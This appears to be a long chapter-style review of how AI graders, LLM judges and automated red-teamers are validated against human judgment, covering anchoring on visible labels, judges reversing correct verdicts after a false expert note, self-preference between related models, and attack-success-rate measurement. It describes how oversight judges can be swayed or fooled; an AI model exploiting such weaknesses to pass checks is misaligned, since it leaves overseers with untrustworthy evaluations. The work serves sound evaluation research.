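Teams often use a human reviewer's verdict twice, first to decide what to do about a transcript and later to check the AI evaluator's accuracy. The check is circular if reviewers saw the evaluator's labels before deciding, because they may have copied some of them.

### How an evaluator can seem to validate itself

Suppose reviewers who can't see a grader's labels would agree with it on a share g of items. When they can see its labels, they adopt them on a share a of items and judge the rest as before. If they are equally likely to adopt a label whether or not they would have agreed with it, the measured agreement is

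a + (1 − a)g

If reviewers adopt the grader's label on 40% of items (a) and agree with it on 70% of the rest (g), measured agreement is 82%, although the grader has not improved.

When annotators check a grader's labels instead of labeling independently, measured agreement rises by a(1 − g), where g is the true agreement and a is the share of disagreements that become agreements. Bad graders therefore gain the most, which makes graders harder to tell apart. At a = 40%, a grader with a true agreement of 90% gains 4 points and one with a true agreement of 50% gains 20. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026), annotators labeled a set of hard examples without seeing any judge's label or reasoning. They agreed with GPT-5.4-mini 87% of the time, the full GPT-5.4 77% and the nano version 67%. If they had checked each judge's labels with a = 40%, the figures would have been 92%, 86% and 80%, and the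 gap between best and worst would have shrunk from 20 points to 12.

Adoption also distorts the error rates. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are violations, and a grader with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9.

| | Independent labels | Labels when reviewers adopt 40% of the grader's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the grader | 89.5% | 93.7% |
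| Apparent precision | 30% | 58% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 93% |
| Apparent violation rate | 5% | 8.4% |

Reviewers confirm 38 of the 95 wrong flags, which nearly doubles the apparent precision. Statistical corrections that rely on the reviewers' labels would also produce a violation rate of 8.4%.

Circularity can also arise without a reviewer, when developers build an evaluator into the system that it will later score. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with Umbrela, a language model evaluator that grades the relevance of search results. Umbrela's grades were used to reorder the results of 60 entries to a 2024 search competition. Human assessors preferred the new order, so the change was a real improvement. But after the reordering, Umbrela and the human assessors disagreed about which of two entries was better for 18% of pairs, up from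 about 8%. Twelve entries scored above 0.95 with Umbrela but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the human assessors. A team that uses a provisional grader to improve a model should therefore measure the result with something else.

### Annotators who saw a model's labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured the effect of visible AI labels in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and over 7,000 annotations. The main task was to tag 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and the pandemic, using 20 themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people tagged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, either listed under the excerpt or already highlighted among the possible answers.

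The majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had assigned without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them, depending on the display. In the formula, this increase corresponds to a majority that adopts about 70% to 80% of the suggestions. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the increase.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored the models against each set of labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of true cases found. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. For the theme "health education and support", GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79. A team that had only the assisted labels would have concluded that both models were fairly good at the task.

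The assisted labels would also have changed what researchers learned from the conversations. Unaided annotators found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's list found 19.

The suggestions may have made the labels better. Someone choosing among 20 themes can easily overlook one, and the unaided annotators often disagreed with each other. Schroeder and colleagues used the unaided majority as their standard, so the experiment can't show which labels were more accurate. A team validating a model has the same problem, because assisted labels would move toward the model's whether the suggestions were good or bad.

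Two other common checks, agreement between annotators and agreement with a second model, would not have exposed the problem. Annotators agree with each other more when they have all seen the same suggestions. All five chose a GPT-4 theme 8% of the time without help and 38% of the time when the interface highlighted it in advance. Llama's labels matched GPT-4's better (F1 of 0.62) than either model's matched those of the unaided annotators, so a second model is not an independent check.

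The annotators were no faster with GPT-4's suggestions. They spent an average of 54 seconds on each excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although some of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They were also more confident in their answers when they had suggestions, so asking them whether they felt sure would have given false reassurance.

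AI suggestions can influence experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), Choi, Akter and colleagues asked four policy specialists to label paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India, using a list of 20 topics. Each specialist labeled one interview unaided and another with GPT-4's suggestions visible. With the suggestions, their average agreement with GPT-4 rose from 43.9% to 71.5%, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. GPT-4's apparent precision rose from 44% to 71%.

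Agreement rose for every specialist and every interview, but one specialist's kappa rose by 3 points and another's by 55. The specialist with the 55-point rise was interrupted throughout both interviews, which fits the earlier evidence that busy people check automated advice less, though this is only one person. Choi and colleagues report a very small p-value, but they calculated it by treating each paragraph as a separate observation. With only four people and four interviews, the size of the average effect is very uncertain.

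The specialists also worked much faster with suggestions, at 225 words per minute instead of 96. That speed makes it very tempting to collect labels this way, but it may also be a warning sign, because someone who reads more than twice as fast is probably checking less.

### When annotators stay critical

Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*. Students labeled German tweets as supporting government measures against the pandemic, opposing them, mentioning them without taking a side, or not mentioning them. Seven students worked unaided. Seven saw suggestions from a small language model that the researchers had trained on 200 tweets labeled by experts. Another seven began with the same model's suggestions and later saw suggestions from a version updated with their own answers.

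On 60 tweets with known expert labels, the unaided students were right 71% of the time, those with the fixed model 91%, and the third group 83%. The students with the fixed model accepted 73% of its suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so they did not become less critical as they went on. They made nearly 300 corrections, if not more. Many of the errors they corrected were easy to spot. For example, the model had classified a tweet about Naomi Campbell wearing a protective suit on a trip as a comment on government measures.

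The accuracy figures are weak evidence of resistance to bad advice, because the 60 test tweets came from the 200 on which the researchers had trained the model. The model's suggestions for those tweets were right 97% of the time, so a student who copied every one would have beaten the group's average. The students' corrections are better evidence. The model was right 68% of the time on tweets held back from training, and the students accepted about 72% of its suggestions, which is close to what careful students would do. But the new tweets had no expert labels, so nobody knows how many wrong suggestions the students accepted. Beck and colleagues also excluded a student who accepted almost every suggestion in under a second each. The exclusion is reasonable for building a dataset, but it removes the clearest case of uncritical acceptance.

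Beck and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which expert annotators showed no measurable bias toward suggested labels. Differences in the task probably explain much of the contrast with Schroeder and colleagues' results. A wrong suggestion is easy to spot when annotators sort a short tweet into one of four defined categories, but with 20 overlapping themes, almost any plausible suggestion can seem to fit. This is consistent with the earlier hypothesis that advice is safer when people can easily check it.

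A small comparison in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) shows why teams may leave labels visible. Two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts and agreed with them 70% to 80% of the time. When the researchers hid the labels, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. The researchers therefore showed the labels for the remaining 160 texts. With two annotators, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect of seeing the labels.

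Hiding the scores from annotators removes one source of error from their labels, but the results can still be ambiguous if the instructions are vague. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports a follow-up in which eight annotators did not see the automated judge's outputs. The judge's precision was 0.456, very different from the figure in an earlier study that used another labeling procedure. However, the annotators barely agreed with one another (Fleiss' kappa of 0.135, where 0 is chance), and they had only brief instructions, while the judge had a detailed scale with examples.

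Dietz and colleagues suggest planting deliberately wrong labels among the evaluator's real ones to see whether reviewers catch them. If reviewers approved 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimated rate at which they approve wrong labels would be about 40%, with a 95% interval from roughly 28% to 54%. With a measured agreement of 82%, the true agreement could then be anywhere from 61% to 75%. Planted errors are therefore a good way to detect copying but a poor way to correct for it. They also need to be as plausible as the evaluator's real mistakes, since reviewers will catch absurd ones more easily.

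### Judge models that see earlier scores

Anchoring also occurs when AI models do all the judging. A team might ask a second model to check the first one's scores, or show a judge the score that an earlier draft received. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how earlier scores affect the ratings that eight models gave to 20 fixed texts, on a scale from 0 to 5 with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt presented the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers had drawn that score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text.

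Across about 185,000 valid ratings, seven of the eight models gave lower average scores when given this information. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge model | Change in average score | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | no clear change |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | no clear change |

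The largest effect was 0.71 standard deviations, for Llama 3.2 3B. Neither a model's size nor its quality predicted whether it would resist the effect, so a team has to test the judge it plans to use. The effect was weakest for code review and stronger for summaries, factual answers and creative writing.

The presence of a prior score sometimes mattered more than its value. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when a prior score was present, with almost no difference between prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9. The experiment can't separate the effect of the score from that of the other details that appeared with it, so a message that an earlier attempt failed may have been enough to lower the average.

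Lowering a score because of a real earlier failure could be sensible, and nothing the models were given indicated that these scores were random. But a judge that is influenced by earlier scores can't independently check them.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 real cases from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. Human labels showed that an older classifier had been wrong on 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. For the other 219 cases, which the classifier had got right, the researchers replaced the old label with a false one. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these cases fell from 76% to 68%, and 17 of its 167 correct answers changed to the false label.

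The researchers tried two remedies, both with GPT-4.1. Step-by-step reasoning increased the effect of the prior score on the one summary they tested, from −0.43 to −0.63. A warning to disregard earlier scores left that effect about the same, at −0.46, but worked better on the campaign cases, where a false label caused no net loss of accuracy and only 7 of 163 correct answers changed to match it. GPT-4.1 still corrected fewer of the classifier's errors when it saw the old label, 23% compared with 30% when it didn't. Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt is simpler and more reliable than telling the judge to ignore it.

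A judge may also need to make the decision itself instead of assessing one it is shown. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, studied systems that decide whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. Three judge models were often poor at separating right decisions from wrong ones when the prompt displayed the system's decision, even when told to reason from the evidence in eight steps. When the models instead decided for themselves whether the entries matched, they separated matches from non-matches almost perfectly for one system on databases with distinctive names.

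Ravideshik and Kejriwal caution that this design changes the task as well as hiding the label, so the improvement may not come from the hiding alone. They also flipped the displayed decision and saw the score change by more than 2 points out of 10 in 53% to 99% of cases. That does not prove bias, because a good judge should change its score when a right decision becomes a wrong one. Still, the design is easy to copy, since a team can have the second model produce its own label and use ordinary code to compare the two labels.

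### Judges that can inspect the evidence

Agentic judges have tools to run code, query databases and open the files that an agent produced. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether this access to evidence protects judges from a false claim. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B as judges on five sets of tasks with known outcomes. After recording each judge's verdict, they ran the judge again with a note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

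The note led a judge to reverse up to 40% of its correct verdicts. In one case, an agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. The judge queried the database and confirmed that all 200 were there, but still failed the agent and wrote that it was deferring to the expert.

In 67% to 75% of the two Claude models' harmful reversals, the judge had collected the right evidence and stated the right conclusion before changing its verdict. The two open-weight models more often invented evidence or stopped looking too early. Three language models sorted the reversals into these types, so the percentages are approximate. The Claude models' reversal rate was higher in runs with more investigation, so asking for more effort may not solve the problem.

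Brown and colleagues also varied the note given to Claude Sonnet 4.6. A claim that an error was present had a much larger effect than a request to check for it. Confident wording had more effect than cautious wording, and a claim from an expert had more effect than one from another AI judge, although the AI judge's claim still had some effect. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10% of correct verdicts. Labeling an earlier score "provisional" would therefore probably weaken its influence on a judge model without removing it. If the judge needs to be directed to a particular step, the prompt should ask it to check that step and leave out the earlier verdict.

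The note sometimes helped, because it was true whenever the judge's first verdict had been wrong. Brown and colleagues tested four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and measured both effects.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Checklist that requires evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
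| Written guidance based on the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass that audits failing verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The one-line instruction prevented the most harm but also removed more than half of the benefit. Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it might work less well against other kinds. They also found that only about a third of the corrections reflected a real improvement in the judge's work, in the form of better investigation.

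Whether the remedy is worthwhile depends on how accurate the earlier verdicts are. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time alone and sees verdicts from a screening tool whose errors are independent of the judge's. If the reversal rates in the table apply and verdicts that agree with the judge have no effect, a tool that is right 90% of the time would raise the judge's accuracy to about 84%, while one that is right half the time would lower it to about 76%. The break-even point is about 71%, and the one-line instruction improves on no remedy only if the tool is right less than about 74% of the time. A team that hasn't validated its tool doesn't know whether the tool's accuracy is above or below these thresholds.

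Showing a judge the tool's earlier verdicts makes the judge unsuitable for validating that tool, even when the verdicts make the judge more accurate. Like a human reviewer, the judge will agree with some of the tool's mistakes because it was shown them.

### Criteria that form during grading

People may not know what they are looking for until they have seen some outputs, which is the best argument for involving them early. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this "criteria drift" and describes EvalGen, a tool that helps people write criteria and build graders to apply them. In a qualitative study of the tool, people needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helped them define the criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs they had seen.

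A reviewer might start with the rule that a model must not give medical advice, then read an answer that tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. The reviewer would probably rewrite the rule. A team that fixed its criteria in advance and kept reviewers away from the outputs until validation would discover too late that the rule needed rewriting.

This is a strong case for showing people outputs, but not for showing them the evaluator's scores. EvalGen asks people to grade outputs while it is still generating candidate graders, then uses their grades to choose among the candidates. In the medical example, the reviewer learns from reading the answer about chest pain, and a harm score of 0.8 beside it would add little.

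Seeing the evaluator's output may even narrow the criteria. Before their experiment on tagging, Choi and colleagues had the same four specialists draw up the list of topics. Two started from GPT-4's suggestions and agreed on 12 topics, most from its list. The other two worked unaided and agreed on 27. All four then settled on a final list of 20, including five topics that GPT-4 had missed, such as policing and surveillance. With only two people in each group, the difference could be chance, and a longer list isn't necessarily better. But the specialists strongly defended the policing topic, and the team might have lost it if everyone had started from GPT-4's list.

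An evaluator can still help by finding unusual outputs. In the example with a 5% violation rate, 100 random outputs would contain about five violations. A mixture of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged outputs would contain about 15, which gives reviewers more of the difficult cases. Reviewers don't need to know which outputs the evaluator flagged, and the mixture keeps them from assuming that everything in the queue is suspicious.

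The grader's scores become useful after reviewers have recorded their own labels. A disagreement may then reveal a mistake by the grader or the reviewer, or a case the criteria don't cover. The people who write the grader's prompt need to see its scores to improve it, so they should not supply the independent labels.

Criteria drift also affects the labels. If reviewers changed their standard after the first 50 outputs, some of the grader's apparent errors may only reflect the old standard. The team should settle the criteria on one set of outputs, then have reviewers label a new random sample for validation without seeing the grader's scores.

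## How well graders and automated red-teamers match human judgment

Once people have labeled a sample without seeing the grader's scores, a team can measure how often the grader agrees with them. In published tests from 2025 and 2026, graders agreed with experts on some tasks about as often as experts agreed with each other, but a good result on one task is weak evidence of how well a grader will do on another.

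### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 language models from nine providers as judges. Across about 541,000 judgments, the models picked the better of two responses. MT-Bench uses the votes of human experts as its standard, JudgeBench labels which answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench pairs a chosen response with a rejected one.

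The table gives Cohen's kappa for six of the judges, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. GPT-5.4 looks barely better than GPT-4o on MT-Bench, but its kappa on JudgeBench is nearly twice GPT-4o's. A team that chose a grader by its MT-Bench score could therefore end up with one that performs close to chance at spotting wrong answers.

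The judges agreed with MT-Bench's experts on 79% to 85% of comparisons, which sounds much better than a kappa of about 0.45. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that probably explains only part of it. The percentages exclude comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If chance agreement is one in three, as Norman and colleagues assume, a kappa of 0.48 means the judge and the expert agreed about 65% of the time. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how ties were handled.

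The same tests show that a judge's consistency reveals little about its accuracy. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdict when it saw the same pair again (a test-retest reliability of 0.99). But it favored the response in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, although each response appeared equally often in both. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar but smaller bias. Some judges were also less stable on harder items. When the researchers swapped the order of the responses, GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 13% of MT-Bench pairs and 38% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became steadier on the harder items.

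There was little support for the older worry that judges prefer longer answers. The correlation between a response's extra length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 models. The labels may be a bigger problem, because Chen and colleagues could often predict them from surface features alone in test sets including MT-Bench and RewardBench. In RewardBench, an attempt to remove the advantage of long answers went too far. The shorter response is now correct in about 60% of pairs, so a judge with a mild preference for short answers would score higher.

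Norman and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that have it built in, and the newest judges they tested date from March 2026, so current graders probably do better on JudgeBench, but that wouldn't help a team still running an older one.

### A cheap grader against non-experts

Many graders score one text at a time instead of comparing two. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compares five ways to build such a grader. The simplest puts the experts' scoring guide, the question and the answer into a single prompt. The table shows how far this grader's scores were from the experts' scores on average, as a share of the scoring scale, when the grader was GPT-4.1.

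| Task | Grader's error | Non-experts' error |
|---|---|---|
| Essays by school students | 13% | 16% |
| Long answers to biology questions | 12% | 19% |
| Responses to harmful requests | 10% | not tested |
| Transcripts of AI agents on a biology task | 4% | not tested |

After Dev and colleagues allowed for differences between individual graders, the advantage over non-experts was 3 points on the essays and 1.5 points on the biology answers, though the biology figure could be due to chance. They estimate that the automated grader used less than a thousandth as much time and money as people would have. Even at crowdwork pay rates, people would have cost over 400 times more.

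This is good evidence that an inexpensive grader can replace untrained raters on some tasks, but the comparison is small. Only three non-experts rated each task. Administrative assistants rated the essays, and research assistants with at most introductory college biology rated the biology answers. The biology answers came from Mistral-7B, a small model whose mistakes are probably easier to notice than those of a leading model. Dev and colleagues call the human comparison a preliminary pilot and advise developers to validate their graders against experts before using them.

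The more elaborate graders rarely did better, and some did much worse. On responses to harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error rose from 10% to 44% when a language model rewrote the scoring guide in more detail, and to 47% when software optimized the prompt. Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimization overfitted to the synthetic examples it used in place of human labels. A team that revises its grader without checking it against human judgments could easily make it worse without noticing.

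### What the scores reflect

A grader that gives separate scores for safety, accuracy and style may not be measuring three separate things. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four models judge responses to 500 difficult user requests from the Arena-Hard Auto benchmark. Each model scored the responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Scores on most pairs of criteria had a correlation above 0.93, so a low safety score may show little more than that the judge rated the whole response poorly.

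The five scores also left 26% of the variation in overall verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and between 71% and 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Some of this may be legitimate, because the instructions asked judges to weigh the criteria differently for different subjects. But readers of the benchmark would not see the problem, because the unexplained variation almost disappeared when Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into a ranking by the benchmark's usual method. All four judges are old by current standards, and newer models may follow a scoring guide more closely.

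A judge that does well on average can still have a serious weakness. Usami and colleagues tested one judge on 485 pairs of answers, and it passed their overall thresholds. But with the strict version of its prompt, it picked the right answer on only 58 of the 154 pairs that tested whether an answer followed precise instructions. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap within a single quality when they tested judges on edited scientific claims. All seven of their judges reacted more to edits that widened a claim, such as changing "in this region" to "in all regions", than to edits that made it more confident, such as deleting "may". The average difference was 12 percentage points. A team that wants to catch overconfident claims should therefore test for them specifically.

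*Neither Valid nor Reliable*, by Chehbouni and colleagues, makes the more basic criticism that researchers usually justify a grader by its correlation with human ratings, which works only if those ratings measure the right thing. In SummEval, people rated five summaries side by side on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies compared those ratings with scores from graders that saw one or two summaries at a time and used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. The paper also cites evidence that the correlation can look artificially high when the human raters are unsure of their answers. A high correlation can therefore come from a poor test, though this doesn't show that graders are bad.

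### When more than one answer is reasonable

Validation can favor the worse of two graders if raters have to choose one answer when they would accept either. Suppose a team has 100 outputs. Raters agree that 20 are toxic and 50 are not. They think both labels are reasonable for the other 30, but the form allows only one answer, and they choose "not toxic".

Grader A labels all 30 borderline outputs "not toxic", as the raters did, but misses 8 of the 20 clearly toxic outputs. Grader B gets every clear case right but labels 15 of the borderline outputs toxic.

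| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the raters' answers | 92% | 85% |
| Verdicts that no rater would accept | 8 | 0 |
| Correct decisions if the team blocks anything a reasonable person could call toxic | 62% | 85% |

Grader A scores higher on the usual test, although all of its disagreements with the raters are real errors and none of grader B's are. If the team wants a cautious filter, grader A also makes 27% fewer correct decisions than grader B. Grader A scores higher because it happens to resolve doubtful cases the same way the raters do, and the form recorded only the raters' final choices.

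The 34% loss that Guerdan and colleagues reported in their preprint needs careful interpretation. They used a public set of online comment ratings whose lowest category combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". Nobody knows how many raters who chose that category would also have accepted "toxic", so Guerdan and colleagues tried different assumptions. The table shows how often two of the five judges made the same decision as people about whether to block a comment.

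| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Choosing a judge by the usual agreement rate gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every row, which is right in the first three rows and wrong in the last two. The 34% comes from the row for 30%. Mistral Small's figures are what one would expect from a judge that flagged almost every comment, so it probably wins the last two rows because the assumption makes nearly every comment count as toxic. The case shows that the best judge can depend on information the labels don't contain, but not that the usual methods typically reduce a judge's performance by a third.

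The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, has broader evidence, from 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, the usual methods selected judges that performed 31% worse.

This problem takes little effort to fix. Raters can mark every answer they consider reasonable, or the form can include a "maybe" option for when both answers are defensible. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, judges chosen using one rating per item with a "maybe" option were as good as those chosen using three ratings per item without it. A single forced answer per item led to a different decision from the full population's ratings on 30% of items.

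### How often anyone validates a grader

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies that used language models to judge medical text or other clinical outputs. The median study had two human evaluators, and 13 studies had none, even though health care should be a field where people check graders carefully.

Testing for bias was even rarer, with 36 of the 49 studies reporting no bias tests. Three studies tested whether the order of the answers mattered, two tested whether a model favored its own outputs, and one tested whether verdicts varied with patients' race, gender or socioeconomic status. No study checked whether the judge's verdicts stayed the same over time.

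The number of evaluators is an imperfect measure of quality, because two careful clinicians can label hundreds of outputs. But two people can't show well how much experts disagree, which in medicine is often a lot. Li and colleagues report that agreement between AI judges and people ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation but from 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. In one large evaluation of complex tasks, a panel of language models agreed with clinicians slightly more than clinicians agreed with each other (0.47 versus 0.43). A grader can hardly do better than that on this measure, and a low score may be due more to the question than to the grader.

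Reported human checks vary in strength. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models comply with research integrity norms, had three people label 1,000 of the 21,600 responses, 200 from each of five prompt styles. Agreement was lowest on prompts that the benchmark classes as covert, both among the people and between people and judges. The project's two judge models agreed with each other more closely (a kappa of 0.94) than any two of the people did (0.85 to 0.89). These figures come from different samples, but they fit the earlier evidence that a second model is not an independent check.

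*What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) used a weaker check. Four annotators rated how appropriate GPT-5-mini's judgments were on 250 responses, and the correlation was 0.82. The annotators rated the judgments instead of scoring the responses themselves, so seeing the judgments could have influenced them, as it did the annotators in earlier experiments.

All of these are published studies. Companies that use graders internally may check them more carefully or less, but there is no similar count for those companies.

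### Why validation expires

A validation result applies to one grader, on one kind of output, at one time. It can become outdated if the model being evaluated changes, if the grader changes, or if the outputs become too difficult for the grader to judge.

A grader may be more lenient toward a new model if the two are related. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models acting as evaluators recognize and favor their own outputs. One possible reason is the familiar style. Another, according to Li and colleagues, is that models from the same family probably have the same gaps in their knowledge. A GPT model grading another GPT model's medical advice may approve an error that results from a gap they share. Of the 49 studies in the review, 27 used only GPT models as judges.

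For example, a grader might catch 80% of an unrelated model's errors but only 40% of the errors made by a model from its own family. A team that validated the grader only on the unrelated model would greatly overestimate how well it checks the related one.

Li and colleagues argue that standard agreement measures can't distinguish accurate grading from shared ignorance. That is true if a team compares the grader with another model or with people who don't know the subject. An expert who recognizes the error would expose the problem, which is a good reason to pay for expert labels when the grader and the model are related. The review presents shared gaps as a risk but does not measure their effect, so the numbers in the example are only illustrative.

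An unchanged grader can also become less accurate as the models it grades improve. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, picked the right response in 88% of RewardBench pairs but only 67% of the harder JudgeBench pairs, where guessing would score 50%. As models improve, more of their errors are likely to resemble those in JudgeBench. This evidence is indirect, because Norman and colleagues compared benchmarks rather than testing one judge on increasingly strong models. It is consistent with the proof by Dorner and colleagues that a grader saves few human labels when it is weaker than the model it grades. An old grader may remain useful where checking is much easier than answering, for example if it has the correct answer or can run the code.

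A grader's validation also stops applying when a newer version replaces it, and the newer version isn't always better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared neighboring versions in two families of models on several benchmarks. Only two of the 18 tests showed a statistically reliable difference after correction for the number of tests. Both were gains from the upgrade between the two smallest Qwen3 models, which raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on one benchmark and by less on another. Successive MiniMax releases never differed by more than about two points.

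Similar accuracy doesn't mean that two versions give similar verdicts. If each is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, they could disagree on up to 40% of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) therefore compares neighboring versions on an identical set of proposals with known defects, and separates three kinds of change that a single average would blur together. Suppose the old version scored three proposals 5, 6 and 7:

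- If the new version scores them 6, 7 and 8, the average has shifted but the order is the same.
- If it scores them 7, 6 and 5, the order has reversed.
- If it scores them all 6, it can no longer tell them apart.

The average stays at 6 in the last two cases, so a team that tracked only the average would miss the more serious changes. In the same tests, extra facts affected the scores about as much as placebo text in the same format, which suggests the judges were reacting to the format.

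A team can detect such changes by running each new version of the grader on outputs that people have already labeled. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update the models they host without telling users, so the team should repeat the test regularly even if it hasn't changed anything.

### What an automated red-teamer can establish

As Anthropic argued for Petri, a red-teamer's transcript can be useful even if the tool's scores are unreliable. If a model helps with something dangerous or deletes a user's files, a person can confirm it by reading the transcript. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this use of red teaming a kind of "existence proof" and exclude it from most of their criticism.

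The person still needs a clear rule for what counts as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests based on AI companies' usage policies. One asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Getting a model to answer the harmless ones would not reveal a failure.

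A confirmed failure shows that a system can fail in a particular way, but not how often it does. To measure frequency, teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. This rate depends on the judge, the set of requests and the definition of an attempt, and a mistake in any of them can make a comparison of rates invalid.

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues reanalyzed, a new attack had a success rate of 89% and an older one had 31%. The researchers generated 392 responses to each request for the new attack and scored the one that looked most harmful, but they scored only a single response for the older attack. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 98%. The two rates therefore measure different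 things, and the gap between them doesn't show which attack is stronger.

As with other graders, a judge can make equally safe systems look different if its error rates differ between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks on each of two systems really succeed, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Their reported figures imply the following error rates.

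| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks that the judge counts | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attacks that the judge counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much less safe only because the judge more readily calls its responses harmful. Checking that the judge is equally accurate on both systems would not reveal the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case with real models, in which researchers noticed that their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviors for a harmful response but rarely made that mistake with other models.

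The RAND result, an average error of 10% on responses to harmful requests, suggests that a safety judge can be fairly accurate overall. But that average covers responses from 24 models, and comparing models requires the judge's error rates on each one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies rarely report these rates, and that many don't define a harmful response precisely enough to tell whether the judge was right. They recommend defining success first, then measuring the judge's error rates separately for each system and type of attack.

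Confirmed failures call for the same caution. If a red-teamer finds 12 failures in one model and 6 in another, the first model isn't necessarily twice as bad, even if people verify all 18. The red-teamer may have made more attempts on the first model, or may be better at finding the kinds of failure that model has.

A red-teaming search that finds nothing is the hardest result to interpret, because there is no transcript to check. Its value depends on how likely the red-teamer was to find a fault if there was one. Suppose a team thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a serious fault, and the red-teamer finds none. The more likely the red-teamer was to find such a fault, the further the team should lower its estimate.

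| Chance that the red-teamer would find a real fault | Chance of a fault after it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |

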